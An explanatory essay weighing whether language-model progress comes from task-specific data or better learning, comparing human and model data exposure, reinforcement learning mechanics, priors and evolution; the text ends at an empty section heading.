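# Sample efficiency of language models: does AI progress come from more task-specific data or from better learning?

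## The argument and the terms it depends on

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of competence. Someone who masters long division from ten worked examples is more sample-efficient at it than someone who needs ten thousand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet people still learn many new skills from fewer examples. Researchers disagree about how big this gap is in a fair comparison, whether it has narrowed, and whether it limits what models can do.

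In *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay of 8 June, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that the gap in sample efficiency between models and people has narrowed much. Patel's podcast reissued the essay on 19 June as *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel estimates that the leading models train on close to a million times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood. The essay gives more space to the human work behind each added skill, which Patel says takes at least hundreds of experts to produce example solutions, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Some of this work is very narrow, and Patel points to job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel argues that models that learned well would not need this help. The essay concludes that models have improved mainly because developers have "dramatically widened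 and improved the data distribution", but grants that companies can earn a great deal this way without closing the gap.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To make a model good at one programming language, or at a niche in healthcare, researchers find or generate a lot of data for that domain and clean it. To make it good at using a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng calls this process piecemeal, but he also says models can generalise to a limited extent, and he expects the combination of this work and that ability to keep progress rapid.

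### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for each possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts with random weights. The training program runs through a huge body of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

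*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the next stage used another 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used 15.1 trillion tokens, then 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The team also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so even this stage no longer uses only what people happened to write.

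Post-training comes next and shapes what the model does with what it has learned. It usually starts with demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token, as it did with web pages. Patel has in mind responses written by paid experts, but other models wrote most of the responses in the roughly 2.3 million demonstrations the Olmo 3 team used. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it lets a developer reuse expertise that someone else has already put into a model. The Olmo 3 team then tuned the model on 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

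The last stage in their sequence is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks many times, and an automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code, rewards the correct attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For longer work, the model practises in an RL environment, a simulated workplace or problem set with automatic scoring. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, writes that demonstrations teach form, preference pairs teach taste, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. Developers vary the order. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, on five separate copies of its largest model, then merged the copies and used demonstrations to repair the remaining weaknesses.

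### Reinforcement learning as a way of making data

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation. The developer uses computation to generate rollouts, a checker selects the good ones, and the model learns to predict those much as it learned to predict internet text.

The mathematics bears this out to a large extent. Both open recipes above use versions of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For one task the model produces a group of rollouts with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, and each rollout gets a multiplier:

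Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then increases Aᵢ × log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token it wrote in that rollout. Suppose two rollouts out of eight pass, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each pass and about −0.58 for each failure. If every Aᵢ were 1, this would be ordinary next-token training on text the model wrote itself.

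Patel's description omits the negative multipliers. The model also learns from the six failures, because training lowers the probability of what it did in them, which predicting a stack of correct solutions does not do. The stack also changes during training, because the model writes different rollouts as it improves.

Patel says that models make hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. Published recipes use fewer. *K2-Horizon* lists 8 to 128 per task, depending on the subject, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 16. Patel's figure may still be accurate for other training runs, since a run can return to the same task and the leading companies rarely publish their settings. Even 16 attempts is many more than the one or two that a student makes at a textbook problem in Patel's comparison.

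Patel adds the condition that the model must already have some chance of finding the correct solution. Under the formula, if every rollout in a group fails, every score equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts, 12% in 128 and 63% in 1,000. The Olmo 3 and K2 teams discard groups in which all rollouts score the same. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* screens tasks beforehand and keeps only those that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

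Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether reinforcement learning needs some initial success, using a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one branch. On graphs with three branches of three points each, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four training methods led it to solve the task. On graphs with ten branches of ten points, it never succeeded at the start and stayed at zero under all four methods, including three designed for scarce rewards. When they added graphs with five branches of five points to the training data, the model learned those and eventually solved the ten-branch graphs too, with no change to the method.

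Patel uses the condition to explain why developers need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories". The experiment supports the condition better than it supports that inference, because the model learned from easier practice tasks without any demonstrations. The easier tasks did have to be well chosen. Graphs with two branches taught the model to look down only two branches, which didn't help when there were ten. The experiment tested one small model on one puzzle, but it suggests that developers must supply some route to a first success, and that expert demonstrations are one of several such routes.

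Earlier training data can also determine whether reinforcement learning works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case where the same reinforcement learning recipe, GRPO, greatly improved reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. Before reinforcement learning began, Qwen had already seen a great deal of worked reasoning and sometimes corrected its own mistakes. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) supports this by proving, in a simplified setting, that success depends on how often the starting model picks the right step. If it does so too rarely, training can reinforce faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

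### Three meanings of sample efficiency

People use "sample efficiency" for three different quantities, and much of the disagreement over Patel's essay comes from switching between them. The first is the amount of text a network with random weights needs in pretraining. The second is the amount of data needed to add a single skill to a trained model by changing its weights. The third is the number of examples a trained model needs in its prompt for in-context learning, which means learning a task from the prompt without changing the weights.

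A new programming language might be released after a model's training ended, with a fifty-page manual and a dozen sample programs. A strong model with the manual in its prompt will probably write short working programs within a few tries, about as quickly as an experienced programmer would. It loses this ability in a new session without the manual. For the ability to last, developers have to train the language into the weights, and one manual is unlikely to be enough for that. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, observes that today's models know the Transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of posts, tutorials and code files, not from the paper that introduced it. Measured by the data this training takes, the same model learns very slowly. A network with random weights, trained on the manual alone, would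 fail to learn the language because it would also have to learn English from the same fifty pages.

Patel uses this case, arguing that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language but a model does, even after pretraining. On Hacker News, the user orbital-decay replied that the direct equivalent is in-context learning, which teaches models new programming languages "just fine" from a few samples, within the limits of what a prompt can hold. The two are measuring different things, and both can be right. A human programmer learns the language quickly and retains it. Current models can learn quickly from examples in the prompt, and they can retain what training stores in their weights, but it is hard to get both from the same small amount of data.

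A similar problem arises when Patel compares a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the vast driving records behind self-driving cars. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the teenager arrives with nearly two decades of "pretraining" in seeing, moving and dealing with people, while the network often starts from nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post discusses, agreed that the raw comparison is unfair but held that a gap remains even after counting this earlier learning. Byrnes replied that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post puts the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two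 years of varied driving, which is still much more than 30 hours.

Patel's answer is that even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what evolution gave people, that would not explain why each further skill takes so much data after pretraining. Patel's argument therefore depends most on how much data it takes to add a skill to a trained model. The million-fold ratio concerns pretraining, so it matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests.

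### More examples of old tasks, or examples of new ones

In Patel's view, developers add training examples close to the tasks a model will face, so that fewer of those tasks lie far from anything it was trained on. "Densifying" the training data is a handy summary of this view, but the word isn't Patel's. Patel describes a data distribution that developers have widened and improved, and widening a distribution is different from adding more examples within the range it already covers.

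Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as additional coding exercises at the same level. Quality means better examples of the same skills. Coverage means which kinds of knowledge and skill appear in the data. If a language model has been trained only on finished financial models in Excel, recordings of an analyst building one step by step would add coverage. Ten thousand more exercises in Python, which every model has been trained on in bulk, would add quantity, while the first thousand in a language new to the model would add coverage.

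The boundary depends on how finely we divide tasks. When the K2 Team trained its model to search the web, it varied the names of the tools, the order of their settings and the wording of the instructions, so that the model would not depend on one format. This could count as one task with dense examples or as many slightly different tasks. The distinction still matters for judging progress. When this year's model can do something last year's could not, a user can't directly tell whether the model has become better at handling unfamiliar work or whether its developers had already trained it on that kind of work.

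### Four separate claims

The essay runs several propositions together, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. The gap in sample efficiency between people and models is very large.
2. Recent gains in what models can do came mostly from data.
3. Such data helps mainly on tasks close to it.
4. General learning has therefore improved little.

General learning here means an ability to pick up new skills from few examples that holds across domains, including domains absent from training.

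The first claim describes the size of the gap and leaves open where progress came from. If better algorithms had cut a million-fold gap to a thousand-fold one, the gap would still be very large, but the second claim would be false. The second claim also depends on what "gains" means. A follow-up on Patel's site, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compares data and model design by their effect on compute efficiency, which is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency can improve while sample efficiency does not. The follow-up also covers only pretraining, and it notes that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

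The second claim also does not establish the third. Data could be the main cause of progress and still have broad effects, if practice in mathematics and programming also made a model better at law. Improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another is called transfer. Pretraining is the obvious precedent, because a model that has only learned to predict text can do many things nobody prepared it for. Patel's evidence that the effects are narrow is that companies buy expert data one occupation at a time. They might do that because nothing transfers, or because buying data for the exact task is the quickest way to a product that works.

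The third claim could be true and the fourth false. Training on each task might improve a model only at that task, while a larger network or a longer prompt made models better at learning from a few examples. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the learning program, can master either game. Evidence that a trained model generalises poorly is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the method that produced it. Forethought, which expects AI progress to accelerate despite AI's need for large amounts of data, also finds it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen over time. Patel likewise writes only that it is "not clear" there has been much progress. Patel's statement is about training, so in-context learning could have improved a great deal in the same years without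 contradicting it. In that case, the fourth claim would be wrong even if everything Patel says about training were right.

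## How much data people and models see

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16 waking hours a day, or about 105,000 hours, that comes to about 210 million words. Patel compares this with "10s to 100s of trillions" of training tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 48,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is about 480,000 times. The ratio passes a million only above 210 trillion tokens. These ratios treat a token as a word. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English, the ratios should be about a quarter lower, which matters little at this scale.

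### Checking the two numbers

Researchers measure children's exposure to language by recording them at home. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews 13 such studies of children up to age five, with averages ranging from 972 to 2,729 adult words per hour. The assumption of 2,000 words an hour is within that range. Over Patel's 105,000 hours, the measured rates give 102 million to 287 million words.

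Patel's rate is probably a little high for small children. Some of the 13 studies recorded for only ten minutes, and parents may talk more than usual when they know someone is listening. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recordings of 84 two-year-olds picked up an average of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from 4,228 in the quietest home to 34,418 in the most talkative. Patel's rate works out to 32,000 words a day, close to the top of that range. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that children are exposed to 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by age 12. The blog post *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which gives 105 million words by age four. The post calls this "ludicrously high", and the average from the 84 recordings would give about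 a quarter as much.

Recordings of small children leave out reading, which adds many words later. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a rough upper bound of 400 million words by age 20, assuming two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years. Its lower bound, for someone who hears little speech and doesn't read, is 30 million. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) starts from students who wore microphones and spoke about 16,000 words a day. If they also heard 16,000 a day, the total by age 20 would be 234 million, half of them the person's own words. The paper also calculates two extreme cases: 545 million words by age 20 for someone who watched television constantly, and 2.1 billion for someone who read at top speed for 16 hours a day from birth.

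*Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining a model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the most of the three, with 33 trillion tokens for its larger model and 32 trillion for its smaller one. The table divides two of these totals by the human estimates, again treating a token as a word.

| Words taken in | Estimate | *Kimi K2*, 15.5 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4*, 33 trillion tokens |
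|---|---|---|---|
| Little speech, no reading, by age 20 (Frank) | 30 million | 520,000 times | 1,100,000 times |
| 2,000 words an hour, by age 18 (Patel) | 210 million | 74,000 times | 157,000 times |
| Conversation only, by age 20 (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 234 million | 66,000 times | 141,000 times |
| Speech and heavy reading, by age 20 (Frank) | 400 million | 39,000 times | 83,000 times |
| Non-stop reading, by age 20 (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | 7,400 times | 16,000 times |

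Based on published totals, language models train on tens of thousands to somewhat over a hundred thousand times as much data as an ordinary adult sees. A ratio of a million, the top of Patel's range, is possible for the leading commercial models, but it is a guess because their developers rarely publish totals. Some developers of open models now withhold the figure too. For example, NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, a later model in the Kimi series, lists the amount of text and image training data as undisclosed.

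Token totals are not strictly comparable between models either, because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, divide it differently. The tokenizer in *Motif 3* (2026) can put several words into one token, so the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers the report compares.

A bigger problem is that the definition of sample efficiency requires comparing learners at equal competence, and the ratio doesn't. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens can write software and answer questions about law, medicine and history in several languages, and no one learns all of that from 210 million words. Developers also keep adding text for as long as it improves the model, so they may have used far more than it needed to match one educated adult. People can also encounter more language than they need. Frank points out that children who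 hear very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### Adding sight, sound and touch

People also learn from what they see and touch. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts a college-age person's total at 350 million words, but warns that comparing this with a model's tokens may mislead, because people meet language in a rich context and models see only the raw text. Patel considers this objection and estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The ratio of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to a person's total would then fall to 3,300 if that total is 10 billion tokens, or to 110 if it is 300 billion.

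A child receives more data than a model if visual input is counted. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes of visual data by age four. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes, about 57 times less. LeCun's rate per fibre is probably too high, since measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth as much. The two eyes also see largely the same scene. With both corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, while a text collection of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes.

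Patel's estimate and the corrected retinal one differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because of compression. Patel's range is equivalent to between 26 and several hundred tokens per waking second, which implies that a few tokens can represent a whole view. At 16 bits per token, the retinal figure is equivalent to about 750,000 tokens per second. Most of that signal is repetition. A child who stares at a wall for a minute, for example, receives about 90 megabytes and learns almost nothing. The token count depends on the encoding even for printed pages. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), the same PDF pages came to about 80 billion tokens as extracted text and about 20 billion as images.

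Patel answers the sensory objection by noting that blind and deaf people lack much of this data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point and adds that deafblind people are just as competent too, except where the missing senses are directly relevant. Byrnes estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If that is about right, a person blind from birth grows up with less than a hundredth of a sighted person's sensory data and no comparable loss of ability.

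This is a good argument against explaining the gap by the volume of sensory data, but a weaker one against explaining it by sensory experience as such. A blind child handles objects, moves through rooms and hears people talk about what is happening nearby, and may learn about shape, distance and cause from far fewer bits than a sighted child receives. Even a deafblind child has touch and movement, while a network trained only on text has no senses at all. In Frank's version of the sensory explanation, experience gives words something to refer to, and touch could do this as well as sight.

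Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but gives no count. A deaf child in a household that signs may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Frank's lower bound of 30 million words better supports the claim that people can manage with much less.

Models train on images and video too, and Byrnes argues that anyone who counts a sighted person's vision should count these as well. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on 15 trillion text tokens and then on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The team's smaller tests worked best when images made up a tenth of the tokens from the start. If the full run used the same share, it included about 1.5 trillion visual tokens, several times the upper part of Patel's range for everything a person senses while growing up. The model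 also averages video frames in groups of four, so its token count understates how much footage it saw.

There is some evidence that training on visual data helps a model with text. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, *Kimi K2.5*'s score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The team reports no comparison with the same amount of additional training on text, so the visual data may not have caused the gains.

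### Whether replay and imagined practice count as data

A model's training total normally includes repeats, so a document processed four times counts four times. The human total counts each sentence once, even though people go over conversations afterwards, rehearse what they will say, and replay some experiences in their sleep. Perhaps these repetitions should count too.

Counting language replayed during sleep does little to close the gap in words between people and models. Replaying language at the waking rate for eight hours a night would raise the human total by half. To reach DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, a person would have to go through every word about 157,000 times. The brain would have to replay experience unconsciously at enormous speed, and Byrnes finds even a much weaker version of this idea implausible.

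The choice of what to count as data matters much more for programs that learn games. EfficientZero V2 gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beats the human reference score on 15 of them, although in Private Eye, an exploration game, it scores about 100 and people score about 70,000. It needs so little real play because it learns to predict how the game will respond, plans with those predictions, and repeatedly reanalyses its old games. On many of these games it is about as sample-efficient as a person when measured by hours of real play, but much less so when measured by the number of situations it works through.

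Byrnes objects to leaving out that second number. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games on an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could play all the others "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. Byrnes adds that someone playing chess in their head, or going over a memory, is mostly not paying attention to the world. Imagined practice therefore replaces other experience, and a person can't add millions of games to a normal life.

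Which number to use depends on the problem. A company that wants a robot to learn from a few hundred costly trials should count real trials, because using more computation to reduce them is a good trade. Anyone asking whether a program learns the way people do needs both numbers. Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice between counting tasks and counting rollouts. Patel's complaint about the cost of experts concerns the number of tasks, while the remark that models must "grind" each task harder than a student does concerns the number of rollouts. A method that learned more from each rollout would need fewer rollouts but might need just as many tasks.

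### Learning to drive

Patel's other main comparison is with a teenager who learns to drive with 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience, Patel says, this is at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

The published mileage supports this for Tesla but only partly for Waymo. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had supervised its driving software for about 10 billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so Waymo's fleet has about 70 times as much experience as the teenager and Tesla's about 3,600 times. If only the teenager's 20 hours of lessons are counted, the ratios are about 330,000 and 17 million. Waymo also trains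 on billions of simulated miles, which could bring its ratio up to Patel's range if simulated experience counts.

Mileage is also a poor measure of training data. Much of it comes from cars that could already drive, and the system probably learns little from an hour on an empty motorway. The target skill levels also differ, since a teenager is still a beginner after 20 hours and the companies want a system that drives better than an experienced adult.

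Part of the difference may come from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger than the largest network that would fit. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy, so a company whose network has to fit in a car may need more driving data to compensate.

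Byrnes argues that if a general algorithm could learn to drive from a childhood's experience and a few lessons, someone would surely have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. Byrnes disagrees that no one has done this because the system would be too big for a car or too expensive to run.

The memory limit alone seems too weak to answer Byrnes. It restricts what a company can sell, but researchers could run a much larger network in a data centre and let it drive in a simulator, and no one has shown a system that learns this way. The computation required is a more plausible reason. In the exchange on LessWrong, Byrnes's opponent denied that the childhood approach would be easier and expected human-like learning to take more computation. The opponent also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a model of the world that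 a system can keep learning from as it acts. The two disagree about how far existing methods are from supplying those ideas.

Patel gives a similar example from robotics. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. People also have years of practice with their own hands, so the robots may have only tens of times as many hours in total. The robots still do the work worse, so the ratio of hours understates the difference in learning in this case.

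### Several causes could produce the same ratio

Current models take in vastly more language than any person, and driving systems log far more time on the road, but the counts don't explain why. Frank lists three possible reasons, which could all be true: people may start with knowledge or constraints that evolution supplied, they may learn from their senses what words refer to, and they may learn more from speech because other people adapt it to them and respond. Frank adds that part of the difference may come from testing, since researchers often give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of help. Any of these explanations, or an inefficient training algorithm, would be compatible with a ratio of 100,000.

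Even among children, a link between hearing more speech and talking more does not establish the cause. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 12 countries. For every 100 extra adult vocalisations an hour, children produced about 27 more of their own. Hearing more speech may lead children to talk more, but talkative children may also draw more speech from adults. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. For models, Frank recommends holding the data constant while varying the design of the learner.

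## What theory says about priors, evolution and size

The first explanation on Frank's list was that people start with knowledge or constraints that evolution supplied. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data. The sample efficiency of a learning method has a definite value only once the prior is specified, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a lamp switches on and off according to a hidden rule. The true rule predicts each result with certainty, while every rival rule gives the actual result a probability of one half. By Bayes's rule, each trial then doubles the odds in favour of the true rule:

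odds after n trials = starting odds × 2ⁿ

A learner who starts out giving the true rule a probability of one half is more than 99% confident in it after 7 trials, when the odds reach 128 to 1. A learner who starts with a million equally likely rules needs 27 trials to pass 99%, about four times as many, even though both learn perfectly from the data they see. A learner who starts out giving the true rule zero probability never finds it, however much data it sees.

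The second learner needs 20 extra trials because it takes 20 doublings to get from one to about a million. For an ideal learner like this, each bit of correct prior knowledge saves one yes-or-no observation. Neural networks fall short of this ideal because they can't compare every possible rule. They adjust their weights gradually, so a good built-in assumption can save them far more data than it takes to write the assumption down. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. That takes a few lines of code, and the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

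### Removing familiar cues from a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on priors. They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They made versions of the game that changed what players could infer from the screen but kept the same layout, rewards and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

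| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures fill the empty space, so it resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 minutes |
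| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects masked at once | About 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes may be too low, because many people gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

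The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish it, and about 6,500 after the researchers replaced the familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million either way. Removing these cues therefore cut the program's disadvantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If masking every cue slowed people 11-fold here, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people. This estimate is rough because the larger game was too hard for the program, so no one could compare the two there.

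Part of what remains may come from priors that the experiment left in place. Players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The tenfold slowdown is therefore probably a lower bound on how much priors help.

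The program also had a prior. It needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar-looking patches alike.

A prior can also hurt performance. In another small game, a princess was in view and rewards were hidden elsewhere. 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

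The experiment does not show where people's priors come from. Some must be learned, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. But people's performance suffered most when the experiment removed the cues that infants use earliest. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that infants treat objects as connected wholes by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. Evolution may have supplied some of the earliest abilities, although even a two-month-old has had time to learn.

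### Whether evolution is humanity's pretraining

If evolution gave people most of what they need, it may be unfair to compare an adult's 210 million words with the trillions of tokens that train a network from random weights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel answers that the genome is too small to store a trained network. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the leading models take up terabytes.

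The figure of 3 gigabytes is too high. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record. The total is 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The sequence would take up 3 gigabytes in a text file that uses one byte per letter. The correction strengthens Patel's argument. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's rough figure for the leading models, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections, since it has only one bit for every 17,000 of the 100 trillion synapses in Patel's estimate.

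This rules out a genome that stores the equivalent of trained weights, but evolution may still have given people a prior that makes most pretraining data unnecessary. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so 210 million words carry a little over a billion bits. The genome could hold several times that much, though most of it serves other functions. The 33 trillion tokens that trained DeepSeek's larger model carry more than 100 trillion bits, about 20,000 times what the genome could hold, so people can't have inherited the contents of a pretraining collection.

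Adam Marblestone runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he tells Patel that he suspects evolution built much of the brain's inherited knowledge into reward functions and loss functions, which set a learner's goals and measure its errors. Language models mostly learn from one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token. The brain may have many signals, for different regions and stages of development, which together work like a curriculum. Marblestone compares them to "a lot of Python code". They could fit in a small genome because each needs only a short description.

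Marblestone follows Steven Byrnes in dividing the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem of older regions with inborn responses. Marblestone's example is a fear of spiders:

1. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision, and makes a person flinch when something small and dark rushes towards them.
2. Other parts of the brain learn to predict the flinch from everything the person knows.
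3. The predictor then responds to the word "spider", which evolution never encountered.

The genome specifies only the flinch and the instruction to learn what predicts it, and the rest comes from experience.

The genome can encode the design of the network and its learning rule just as compactly. As Marblestone points out, the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. The cortex may also be built to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token.

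The evidence for this account is indirect. Surveys of the mouse brain found a much greater variety of cell types in the regions that correspond to the steering subsystem than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution wired those regions in detail and left the cortex mostly to learning. Marblestone stresses that nobody knows how these cells are connected, what most of them do, or what learning rule the brain uses.

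Patel accepts a version of this account, and suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions while the brain still does the equivalent of training its weights during life. On that view, people need little data partly because evolution gave them a better way of learning, which would count against the idea that existing training methods only lack a head start. Whether to call an inherited reward function a prior or part of the learning algorithm is largely a choice of words, and current models don't have one.

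In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on whether human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities, Quintin Pope also places most learning within a lifetime. At an assumed two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection shifts the mix of genes slightly once per generation. Pope adds that culture passes on some of what each generation learned, so children get better training data than their parents had. Good teaching may therefore explain part of people's efficiency, but it can't easily explain the whole gap with language models, which learn from the same culture in written form.

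Evolution can also be counted as earlier training data. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested processes, in which a slow and wasteful outer process, such as natural selection, shapes a fast and sample-efficient inner one. A full count of the data behind human learning would then include the lives and deaths of all our ancestors. A comparison that includes them should also include the failed experiments that led researchers to today's network designs, since token totals leave out those experiments too.

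Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the stages of human and machine learning don't match one to one. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why models need so much data. Amodei agreed that the difference in sample efficiency is real and puzzling, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. Models start from random weights, while a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

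The storage argument doesn't refute this, because Amodei doesn't claim that evolution stored a trained network. But the analogy doesn't imply any particular amount of pretraining data, so it would fit a ratio of a hundred as well as a million. It is also hard to test. Patel asked in reply why companies build practice environments for ordinary office software if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to produce broad generalisation, as varied text did in pretraining, rather than to cover every skill.

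### How much data a larger network could save

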